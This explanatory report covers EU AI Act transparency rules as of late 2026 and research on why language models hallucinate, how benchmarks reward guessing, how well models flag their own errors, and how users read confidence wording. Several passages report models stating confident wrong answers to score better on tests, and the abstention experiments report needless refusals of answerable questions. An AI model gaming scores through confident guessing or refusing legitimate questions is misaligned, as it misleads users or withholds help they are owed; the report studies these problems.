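### What the EU AI Act requires in late 2026

The EU AI Act is binding and took effect in stages after August 2024. It covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and the organisations and professionals that use those systems in their work (deployers). In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed many of the rules that matter most for trust.

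The rules that affect ordinary chatbot users most directly are in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, though providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add them. An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. That exception fits Koskinen's argument that somebody should be able to answer for what a system produces. But none of these rules would have helped with the 27%, because Illingworth already knew he was using an AI system, and readers cannot learn from a label how often such systems are wrong.

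Developers of the general-purpose models that chatbots run on must also document their models and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that developers of older models have until 2027 to comply. The summary makes the training data less secret, but a historian is unlikely to find out from it whether the model learned much about her period.

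Providers and deployers must also support their staff's understanding of AI. The original Act required them to take steps to ensure a sufficient level of this "AI literacy". The 2026 amendment requires only measures that support its development, and explicitly does not require anyone to guarantee a particular level. The EU said a stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies.

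Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act set detailed rules on transparency, oversight and accuracy, but only for "high-risk" systems, and they do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

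Article 13 in the European Commission's consolidated text will require providers to give deployers, such as hospitals or employers, instructions that include the system's expected accuracy, how they measured it and any known circumstances that may change it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people. A patient or job applicant may never see these instructions. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not set a figure.

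Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether a duty of awareness is enough. They argue that a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias, and that the Act does not deal with these causes properly because it puts too much of the responsibility on providers. For example, an official whose employer gives her three minutes for each application may know about automation bias and still accept nearly every recommendation, and the provider may not know about the time limit.

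Of the cases Karnatak and colleagues discuss, résumé ranking falls most clearly under the high-risk rules. A research tool for judges may be high-risk, but the same category does not cover one for lawyers in private practice. A general chatbot that answers a patient's question about her medication usually falls outside these rules too, unless its provider intends it for medical use.

The Act provides for outside oversight. The Commission's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to give it access to their systems and explain them, and can appoint independent auditors to help. But the office can only enforce duties that are in the Act, and as of December 2026 these do not include telling chatbot users how often the answers are wrong.

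### How the official frameworks compare

A user deciding whether to rely on an answer would benefit from an error rate for that kind of question and a signal of how uncertain this answer is. She would also benefit from some assurance that people like her can use such information. The official frameworks provide for these three things to different degrees.

| Framework | Status in December 2026 | Error rates for particular kinds of question | Signal of uncertainty on each answer | Test of whether users can act on what is disclosed |
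|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's guidelines (2019) | Voluntary | Not required; suggest communicating overall accuracy | Recommend that systems indicate how likely errors are | Not required; organisations assess themselves |
| NIST framework (2023) | Voluntary, under revision | Optional | Not required | Recommends assessing operators' proficiency |
| Generative AI supplement by Autio and colleagues (2024) | Voluntary | Not required | Not required | Suggests studying how users interpret and act on AI content |
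| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly; known circumstances that affect accuracy, and some results by group of people | Not required | No specific test; overseers must be able to interpret and override outputs |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Binding since August 2026 | Not required | Not required | Not required |

How much Articles 13 to 15 will add depends on how regulators read them. For example, if a provider sold the chatbot that is right on 98% of common questions and 60% of obscure ones for a high-risk use, it might declare an overall accuracy of 94.2%. A regulator could reply that the instructions must mention obscurity because it is a known circumstance that affects accuracy. The provider might then warn only that accuracy "may be lower" on unusual questions, without giving the 60% figure. A European standard on accuracy and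 robustness could settle such details, but the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, lists it as still in development.

### The case for general rules

Lawmakers have good reasons not to write error rates into law. One figure could not suit both a tool that drafts job advertisements and one that recommends drug doses. As arc42's *NIST AI RMF* explains, the American framework describes a process for managing risk rather than a fixed set of controls, so organisations in different fields can adapt it. A chatbot's provider would also have to choose which questions to test, as a certifier does. If a law named a particular test, developers might train their models to pass it without making them more accurate elsewhere.

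A rule requiring a confidence figure on every answer could fail in a similar way. A provider could comply by giving every answer the same well-calibrated figure, as in Yona and colleagues' example. A general duty to make outputs interpretable at least lets a regulator object that such a figure is useless.

A provider can comply fully with general rules without finding out whether its disclosures help anyone. Lawmakers could require it to find out without setting a permitted error rate. The EU has a similar rule for medicines, whose package leaflets must reflect consultations with patients to ensure they are clear and easy to use. Lawmakers could likewise require AI providers to report accuracy separately for each use they advertise and to test their warnings on representative users.

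Suppose a provider shows people 100 answers, 80 of them right. Without warnings, people accept 76 right answers and 16 wrong ones. With warnings, they accept 75 right answers and eight wrong ones, so the warnings help them reject errors. If they instead accepted 68 right answers and 14 wrong ones, acceptance would have fallen by ten percentage points for both kinds of answer. The warnings would have made people more sceptical in general, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

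Such tests cost money, and the provider would have to repeat them when a new model or interface changed how people responded. This burden is a good reason to require them first where errors can do serious harm, and to let small companies share tests or use simpler ones. It is a weaker reason to exempt the largest developers, which already have the users and staff to run them.

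## Can a model tell which of its answers are wrong?

A provider can warn users about particular answers only if some signal in the system distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. Whether such a signal exists depends partly on why models give false answers.

### How training produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it to be more useful and, often, to hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would lead to errors even if every document were true. They think many of these errors survive post-training because of how developers grade models.

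A pretrained model that always answered "I don't know", or only repeated its training documents, could avoid mistakes, but it would not fit human language well, which is the aim of pretraining. To work out how often a well-fitted model must err, Kalai and colleagues compare producing text with the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. Half of the test items are valid texts of the kind in the training data, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task because it gives every possible text a probability. It classifies a text as valid if that probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors.

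The two tasks are linked by an inequality:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of yes-or-no judgements that are wrong) − V/E − δ

The error rate is the chance that the model produces an error. V is the number of valid responses to a question, and E is the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's output is above the cutoff and how often the training text is.

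The proof covers both kinds of misjudgement. If the model rates a false statement above the cutoff, it will produce that statement at least as often as the cutoff implies. If it rates true statements below the cutoff and δ is small, its own output falls below the cutoff about as often as true text does, and nearly all statements below the cutoff are false. The factor of two appears because true and false items each make up only half of the yes-or-no test.

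Birthdays show how the numbers work. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. If 10% of the model's judgements are wrong and δ is 1%, its error rate must be at least

2 × 10% − 0.5% − 1% = 18.5%

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, the developer could improve the model's fit by scaling up or down all the probabilities above the cutoff, and training makes such adjustments automatically. Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a form of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities of texts, not the confidence a chatbot states to its user.

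Models misjudge whether an answer is valid for several reasons. Some models are bad at a particular task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered two or three in each of ten separate trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and correctly counted one. Training documents also contain mistakes, which models may repeat. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has never come across a particular birthday cannot work it out.

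If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. When many facts turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all, and the model is likely to get those wrong, though it may well have memorised the dates it saw once. By the same method of estimation, which goes back to Alan Turing, a birdwatcher who has recorded 100 sightings, 20 of them of species she saw only once, should expect about a fifth of her next sightings to be of new species. A model asked about a birthday missing from its training data has 365 equally good candidates, and it states one confidently because that is how dates usually appear in its training text.

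The account fits the difference between common and obscure questions that troubled the reliabilists. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because so many documents mention it. But the account does not imply that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never make an error. Their inequality implies that such a program would have a large δ. Post-training can move a model in that direction.

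### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers usually judge their progress by benchmarks, and most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score each answer as either right or wrong and count "I don't know" as wrong. On such a test, a model that guesses when it is unsure will score higher than an otherwise identical model that abstains.

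Take a model that is 70% sure of an answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one earns nothing, its expected score from answering is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Abstaining scores 0, so it should guess. In fact it should guess even if it is only 1% sure. If each error costs 3 points, the expected score becomes

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

and it should abstain. With this penalty, answering is worthwhile only for a model that is more than 75% sure. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes t the break-even level of confidence, so a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9.

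Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt penalties for wrong answers and to state the threshold in the instructions, as some national exams do. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that often declines to answer will score better under harsh marking, and one that usually guesses will score better under lenient marking. Stating it lets the same model adapt and do best under both. They doubt that special hallucination tests will change much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

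The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination is due to grading. Some leaderboards have begun to change. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, introduced a version of its main index in which accuracy on a test of factual knowledge counts for 10% of the total and not hallucinating on that test counts for 5%. This gives developers who want to top the index some reason to teach their models to abstain. But better incentives will help only if a model can tell which questions to abstain on.

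### Calibrated confidence that sorts answers badly

Yona and colleagues doubt that current models are good at telling which of their answers are wrong. They point out that researchers have repeatedly extracted well-calibrated confidence scores from language models, but that such scores do not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones well. They think developers have reduced factual errors mostly by training models on more facts, and much less by making them better at recognising which facts they lack.

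The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose a model's three right answers have confidence scores of 90%, 80% and 60%, and its two wrong answers have 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

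In the studies that Yona and colleagues collected, AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. One method, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when researchers repeat the question, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Most of these models are older, so the range is better evidence about systems from 2023 and 2024 than about current ones.

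Their simulation shows what such scores mean in practice. They generated data for an imaginary model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has well-calibrated confidence, but an AUROC of only 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by declining the least confident answers, the model has to throw away 52% of its right answers. If both error rates are shares of all the questions asked, the result for 100 questions looks like this:

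| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Declining when unsure | 36 | 5 | 59 |

The model declines 59 questions, 39 of which it would have answered correctly. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range, it would still withhold about 28% of its correct answers. That loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues say no published method comes near that level on questions of this kind.

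This would explain why developers have often preferred models that answer nearly everything. A developer can lower the hallucination rate just by making a model decline more often, so Yona and colleagues want researchers to show that a new method keeps more right answers at the same error rate.

Yona and colleagues also argue that the weakness is not limited to how a model responds. Researchers have trained models to report deliberate violations of safety rules, but the same training did not get them to report hallucinations. Yona and colleagues suggest that a model cannot report an error it has no internal sign of. They acknowledge that better methods of reading a model's internal state may yet find such signs, but doubt that one signal of truth exists for every obscure fact.

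### Faithful uncertainty

Their remedy is to let the model state its uncertainty along with its answer. They call this stated uncertainty faithful if it matches the model's internal uncertainty, which is the likelihood that it would give a conflicting answer if asked again. For example, a model should say "I'm confident" only if it would probably repeat its answer.

Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers and is well calibrated, so about 60 of them are right. If it abstains on all of them, the user avoids about 40 errors but loses the 60 right answers. If it gives all of them with suitable hedges, the user gets the right answers and a warning that any of the 100 could be wrong. She can then decide which to act on or look up, based on what she knows about the stakes. Doctors earn trust in a similar way when they make clear whether they are giving a diagnosis or a hunch.

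Yona and colleagues think this goal is more achievable than eliminating errors, because a model's wording only has to match its own confidence, not the facts. Developers can check the match by asking the same question many times and seeing whether the answers vary. Current models do badly at this, often using confident language even when their answers vary. Training them to do better is difficult because the right hedge depends on what the model has learned, which changes during training. If a developer trains a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it has meanwhile learned, the hedge is false. A model might also learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, which could be mistaken for self-knowledge.

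Faithful uncertainty cannot help with errors that a model makes consistently. If Claude had given the 27% figure every time Illingworth asked, a perfectly faithful Claude would have stated it without hedging. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge will remove them.

Hedging does not improve discrimination either. At an AUROC of 0.71, a randomly chosen right answer will have a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 29% of the time (ignoring ties), and the hedges will be misplaced to the same degree. Hedging does let the user choose how confident an answer must be before she accepts it, which helps only if she reads the hedges correctly.

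### How often current models guess

More recent models show that guessing is at least partly under developers' control. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which Artificial Analysis now runs on new models. A model may decline to answer. The firm reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

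wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it did not give the right one. "Guessing rate" is a clearer name, though an imperfect one, because a model may also be sure of a wrong answer.

The rate varies widely between leading models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were tested at maximum reasoning effort and the Google models at high effort.

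Astra's 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it fails to get right, not among all its answers. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right and had a guessing rate of 59% would give wrong answers to about six of the other ten. A model that got only 40 right but had a guessing rate of 11% would give wrong answers to about seven of the other 60. The second model's guessing rate is far lower, but it gives slightly more wrong answers because it fails on many more questions.

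To find the actual share of wrong answers, we need each model's accuracy. Artificial Analysis reports 58% for Carbon and 48% for Argon. For Opus 5.5 it reports a net score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Since half of the questions Opus did not get right were wrong answers, its accuracy a must satisfy

a − 0.5 × (1 − a) = 0.48

which gives about 65%. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the current table, is right on 79% of questions with a net score of 67, so it is wrong on 12% and its guessing rate is about 57%.

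According to the announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra, only Fable was more accurate, but the announcement does not give Astra's own accuracy. It should be between 65% and 79%, which means Astra answered between 12% and 21% of all questions wrong.

The net score subtracts one point for each error, so it suits a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. The table below also shows how the models would score with penalties of 3 and 9 points per error.

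| Model | Right | Guessing rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

The scores use unrounded figures where possible. Fable is clearly best when the penalty for errors is small. With a penalty of 3, it is roughly level with the two Gemini models, and with a penalty of 9, Argon is best. These comparisons are a little unfair to the models that abstained less, because they might have abstained more if the instructions had included a heavy penalty.

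Models have improved quickly on this test. When it came out in November 2025, the best net score was 13 and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026, so earlier and later scores are not strictly comparable, but the change removed easy questions and lowered most models' scores. Fable leads mainly because it gets more answers right, which fits the claim that developers have mostly added knowledge, though the Gemini 4 models fit it less well.

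### Did caution cost correct answers?

Argon seems to have lost some right answers by guessing less often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that the model was right on 50% of the older set of questions, five percentage points below its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 13 below GPT-6 Astra. Its guessing rate was 15%, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Out of 100 questions, GPT-6 Astra gave about 13 more right answers than Argon and 11 more wrong ones, so their net scores were almost equal, at 43 and 42.

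If the two models had learned the same facts, this would mean that Argon declined 24 questions that it would have answered correctly only slightly more than half the time. Declining such questions is a good decision for many purposes. But two companies trained these models on different data, and Argon may have learned fewer facts.

Comparing Argon with Carbon, which Google released to selected users a month later, is similarly inconclusive. On the new questions, Carbon gets ten more right out of every 100 and only two or three more wrong. Carbon may have learned more facts, or Argon may have been declining questions that it would usually have got right, and Google made Carbon decline fewer.

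In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment that illustrates the difference between timidity and good judgement. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model much smaller than the ones above. They first had the model rate its own answers, and released only those whose calibrated rating exceeded a threshold. Then they trained a separate checker on 8,000 of the model's answers, marked right or wrong, and used its ratings instead. The answers were the same in both cases.

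On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the system with the trained checker answered 31% of questions, compared with 20% before, and the error rate among its answers fell from 23% to 14.5%. For every 1,000 questions, that is about 264 right answers and 45 wrong ones, compared with 156 right and 46 wrong before. Right answers rose by two thirds while errors hardly changed, so the checker was better at sorting right answers from wrong ones, and it passes the test that Yona and colleagues propose.

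The improvement carried over poorly to a second set of factual questions, NQ-Open. The checker did better than the self-ratings, but the penalties for errors still outweighed the credit for right answers, so the system would have scored higher by never answering. A checker that works only on the kind of question it was trained on is of limited use in a chatbot, where people may ask about anything. Terven and colleagues also tried to train the model itself to account for the penalty, but the results were inconclusive.

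### Missing knowledge or a failure to act on it

The checker's success on TriviaQA suggests that a model can contain information about its errors that its confidence ratings don't fully reflect. Two other studies from 2026 looked for such information, one inside the model and the other in how its answers change when a question is reworded.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) tested ten open models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others asked about a passage that did not contain the answer. The paper compared the model's strongest tendency to begin an answer, just before it wrote its first word, with its strongest tendency at that point to begin something like "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the tendency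 to answer was still stronger on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

They then traced this decision to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of the components they examined. The components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the abstaining components reduced unsupported answers from 30% to 20% but increased needless refusals from 32% to 42%. A small network that read all of these components separately made the right decision 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more than the models did by default, and cut needless refusals to 13%.

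For these questions, the models fail partly because they do not act on information they already have. But Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up most of the errors in the Artificial Analysis test. Recognising that a passage never mentions memory is a different task from recognising that a recalled date is wrong.

Kim and colleagues studied wrong answers to answerable questions in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They reworded each question, varied the instructions and changed how randomly the model picked its words. For 62% of the errors, at least one of these changes produced the right answer, so they concluded that the model had the relevant knowledge and had failed to use it. In another 36%, the model stayed wrong throughout and never expressed doubt.

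When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know", the share of these persistent, confident errors fell from 36% to 4%, and most of the others became expressions of uncertainty. However, the researchers stopped counting an error as persistent if the model expressed uncertainty under any one of the variations. Their result shows that these models could be prompted to express uncertainty about most such questions, but not that they would do so whenever a user asked.

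The 62% needs a similar qualification, because for a typical question in that group, only about 13% to 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer. A model that is right one time in six may have some trace of the fact, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which version to believe. She could still notice that the answers disagree, and a faithful model would report that kind of uncertainty.

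The 4% that remained are close to what Yona and colleagues call honest mistakes. Methods that look for signs of uncertainty missed half of them. Signals from inside the model worked better than its wording, as expected when errors are stated without hedging. Supplying outside information was the only kind of remedy that corrected a substantial share of persistent errors, about a fifth.

The limit seems to be partly missing knowledge and partly a failure to use the information the model has. When a model lacks the facts to answer correctly, there is often some sign of this, which better training could turn into a hedge or a refusal. The most persistent errors come with little or no sign that anyone has learned to read reliably. No one knows how common each kind of error is in the best current models, because the studies that looked inside models or reworded questions used much smaller models.

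It would help a great deal to know how models would answer the questions they decline, but Artificial Analysis only records what they do when they may abstain. Out of 100 questions, Argon gets 48 right and two wrong, and leaves about 50 unanswered or only partly answered. If researchers made it answer those 50 too and it got only ten right, its original decision to answer, treated as a confidence score with two levels, would have an AUROC of 0.89, above the range that Yona and colleagues found. If it got 30 of the 50 right, the AUROC would be 0.76, and much of its low guessing rate would be due to caution.

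A second experiment would be needed to find out whether the remaining errors are detectable. Researchers could train a detector on a leading model's internal states, using questions from some subjects, and then test it on other subjects. If it reached an AUROC of 0.95 there, missing knowledge would no longer be a good excuse for confident errors, because the model's internal states would have contained a usable warning that its answers left out. If detectors stayed near 0.85 no matter how much training data they had, that would support the view of Yona and colleagues that the information often isn't there.

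## Do people read confidence and fluency correctly?

Most chatbots do not show users the model's confidence in an answer, so users have to guess how likely the answer is to be right from its wording, length and tone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this by comparing their confidence in a model's answers with the model's own.

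### Two gaps between people and models

The experiments used three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Steyvers and colleagues calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible replies. They then asked the model to explain its answer and showed the explanation, but not the probability, to 122 people recruited online in the United States. Each person read 40 explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

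To measure calibration, they grouped the answers by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged these differences. They measured discrimination with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They call the difference between people and the model in calibration the calibration gap, and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap.

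| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of the model (percentage points) | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Calibration error of people, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Calibration error of people, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC of people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC of people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

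With ordinary explanations, people's confidence in GPT-3.5's answers was off by about 26 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for the model's own confidence. On multiple-choice questions, most of people's error was overconfidence. On trivia questions, people's confidence was about as well calibrated as the models'. But for all three models, people's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much less well than the model's own confidence did. People rated a right answer above a wrong one only about 60% of the time.

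The choice of questions probably exaggerated people's overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues wanted answers at every level of model confidence, so they included many more hard questions than a random sample would have. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the original 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of those shown to participants, so someone who expected the usual 85% would have looked overconfident. This doesn't explain the poor discrimination, because AUROC depends on how a person ranks the answers, not on how high her ratings are overall.

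Few participants could have judged the multiple-choice answers from their own knowledge. They also answered these questions themselves after seeing the model's reply, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were not clearly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers. So the experiment mostly measured what a layperson can tell from the text alone, and a specialist would presumably do better in their own field.

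### Longer answers seem more convincing

In a second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The shortest kind gave only the answer and a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

People had the most confidence in long explanations, less in short ones, and the least in bare statements. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, which is no real difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy.

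They suggest that training may have made this worse. Developers often ask people which of two responses they prefer, then train the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. People tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, so a model trained this way may learn to write explanations that are more convincing than its confidence warrants. The experiments did not test this hypothesis.

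### Wording that matches the model's confidence

How sure the model sounded also strongly affected people's confidence in its answers. They were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in "I am somewhat sure" and most confident in "I am sure". To test whether this wording could help people judge answers, Steyvers and colleagues selected the ratings where it happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" ratings if the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" ratings if it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" ratings if it was higher.

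In these selected ratings, people's AUROC rose from about 0.59 to between 0.65 and 0.69. This closed 65% of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, 51% for GPT-4o mini and 35% for PaLM 2. The calibration gap also shrank, and on the trivia questions people were slightly better calibrated than the model, whose confidence tended to be too low. Results were similar in a further experiment, in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound either more confident or less confident.

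This was a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which tends to overstate how well a method works. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, so the matching closed a little over a third of the gap. But participants saw the hedges at random, so they had no reason to learn that the hedges meant anything. Users of a chatbot with dependable hedges might learn to give them more weight.

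Matched wording helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate because they didn't know better ones. A warning is most useful to someone who can look up the answer or decide not to act, as participants could outside an experiment.

### Some hedges work like refusals

The choice of hedge matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, recorded how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on answers introduced by different phrases. Some of the results are below.

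| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People clearly responded to the phrases, but not always in ways a developer could predict. Reliance was 52% for "pretty sure" and 80% for "pretty certain", though the two mean much the same. All the published figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses to each phrase, so small differences between phrases may be due to chance.

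The low reliance figures are a problem for Yona and colleagues' proposal that models should hedge instead of abstaining. If a model that is right 60% of the time introduces 100 answers with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and users rely on only 4% of them, they will use about four answers, of which two or three will be right. They will miss nearly as many correct answers as if the model had declined to answer. "I'm not sure" was also by far the most common expression of doubt that chat models produced in *Relying on the Unreliable*.

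People may not have thought these answers were nearly always wrong, since someone can sensibly decline to use an answer they give a 40% chance of being right. But "I'm not sure" could describe either a 60% or a 20% chance, and a hedge should distinguish between them. Another 2024 study, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, tested first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...". Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) report in *When Should I Trust This?* that these hedges affected both trust and reliance, and that the effects depended heavily on the phrasing.

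### What people think "85% confident" means

A percentage avoids the vagueness of words, but people may still disagree about what it measures. In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least once a week. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was. When they explained what its confidence would mean, they gave several conflicting accounts:

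- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the source it cites
- a sign that the chatbot has already checked the answer.

Suppose a chatbot puts "85% confident" under an answer of ten sentences. If users take this as the chance that the whole answer is correct, they should expect about 15 in 100 such answers to be wrong. If they take it as the share of the answer that is correct, they should expect a mistake or two in nearly every answer. If they take it as a measure of how well the answer matches its source, the answer may still be wrong because the source may be wrong. If they think it means the chatbot has already checked the answer, they have a reason not to check at all. One participant said, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another would have used the figure to decide "how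 much research I should put in myself".

Several people switched between these readings during a single interview. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because a number seemed more exact, but they disagreed on what it was a percentage of. Eight young people are too few to establish how common each reading is, but their interviews show that even a perfectly calibrated figure can mislead a user if the display doesn't explain it.

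### An experiment with 5,151 people

Warren and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment, in June 2025, with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the recommended dose of a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was right in half of the conditions and wrong in the other half. For example, the wrong plant answer was to water every day, and the wrong physics answer multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing.

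The screenshots also differed in what appeared with the answer. Some showed only the answer. Others added a confidence label ("high" or "low"), the same information in a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). The rest added source icons, either alone or with wording that suggested high or low confidence.

Before they learned the truth, people rated the wrong answers almost as accurate as the right ones (3.63 versus 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 5). The difference was 0.16 standard deviations (d = 0.16). If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

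Once people learned whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong, trust differed greatly between the two groups (d = 1.94). It fell by an average of 1.4 points among people who learned that the answer was wrong, and rose by about half a point among those who learned that it was right. A drop is unsurprising, but the size of the change suggests that people had trusted wrong answers because they couldn't tell they were wrong, not because they didn't care about accuracy.

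### Type of indicator and level of confidence

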